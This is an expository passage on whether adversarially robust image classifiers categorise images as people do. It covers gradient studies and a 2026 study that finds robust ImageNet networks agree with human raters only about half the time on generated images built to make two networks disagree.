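Robust networks seem to respond to patterns that people also recognise. Tsipras and colleagues plotted input gradients and found that those of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features. When they changed an image along a robust network's gradient, well beyond the perturbation limit used in training, the image often came to resemble another class. Doing the same with an ordinary network produced only a noisy version of the original.

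A network that doesn't respond to faint patterns has to rely on larger ones, which people are more likely to notice. The attacked images that misled both Bartoldson's network and the human raters fit this explanation. But a network and a person who respond to some of the same visible patterns may still divide images into classes differently.

In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four robust ImageNet networks and searched for images to which two of them confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". An image generator produced the candidates, so the images contained object-like shapes instead of noise. The search used only the networks' outputs, so masked gradients couldn't have affected it. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each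 of 1,008 images.

Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images built to expose it. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed with each other, the networks agreed with them only about 50% of the time.

The average over the four networks has to be about 50%, because the two networks always disagree and any label a person chooses matches exactly one of them. As Reznik and colleagues point out, a single network could still have scored above 85% if it had classified the images as people do, but none of the four came close.

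Their test of 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, is stronger evidence. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more often.

This is compatible with the earlier evidence about gradients. Adversarial training controls a network's answers in small balls around photographs, and the generated images lie outside them, so a wide search can still find confident mistakes in a robust network. The study included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show whether robust training brings a network closer to human judgement. Earlier work that Reznik and colleagues cite suggests that it does, at least on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In that work, researchers built images on which a robust and an ordinary network disagreed,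 and people tended to agree with the robust one.
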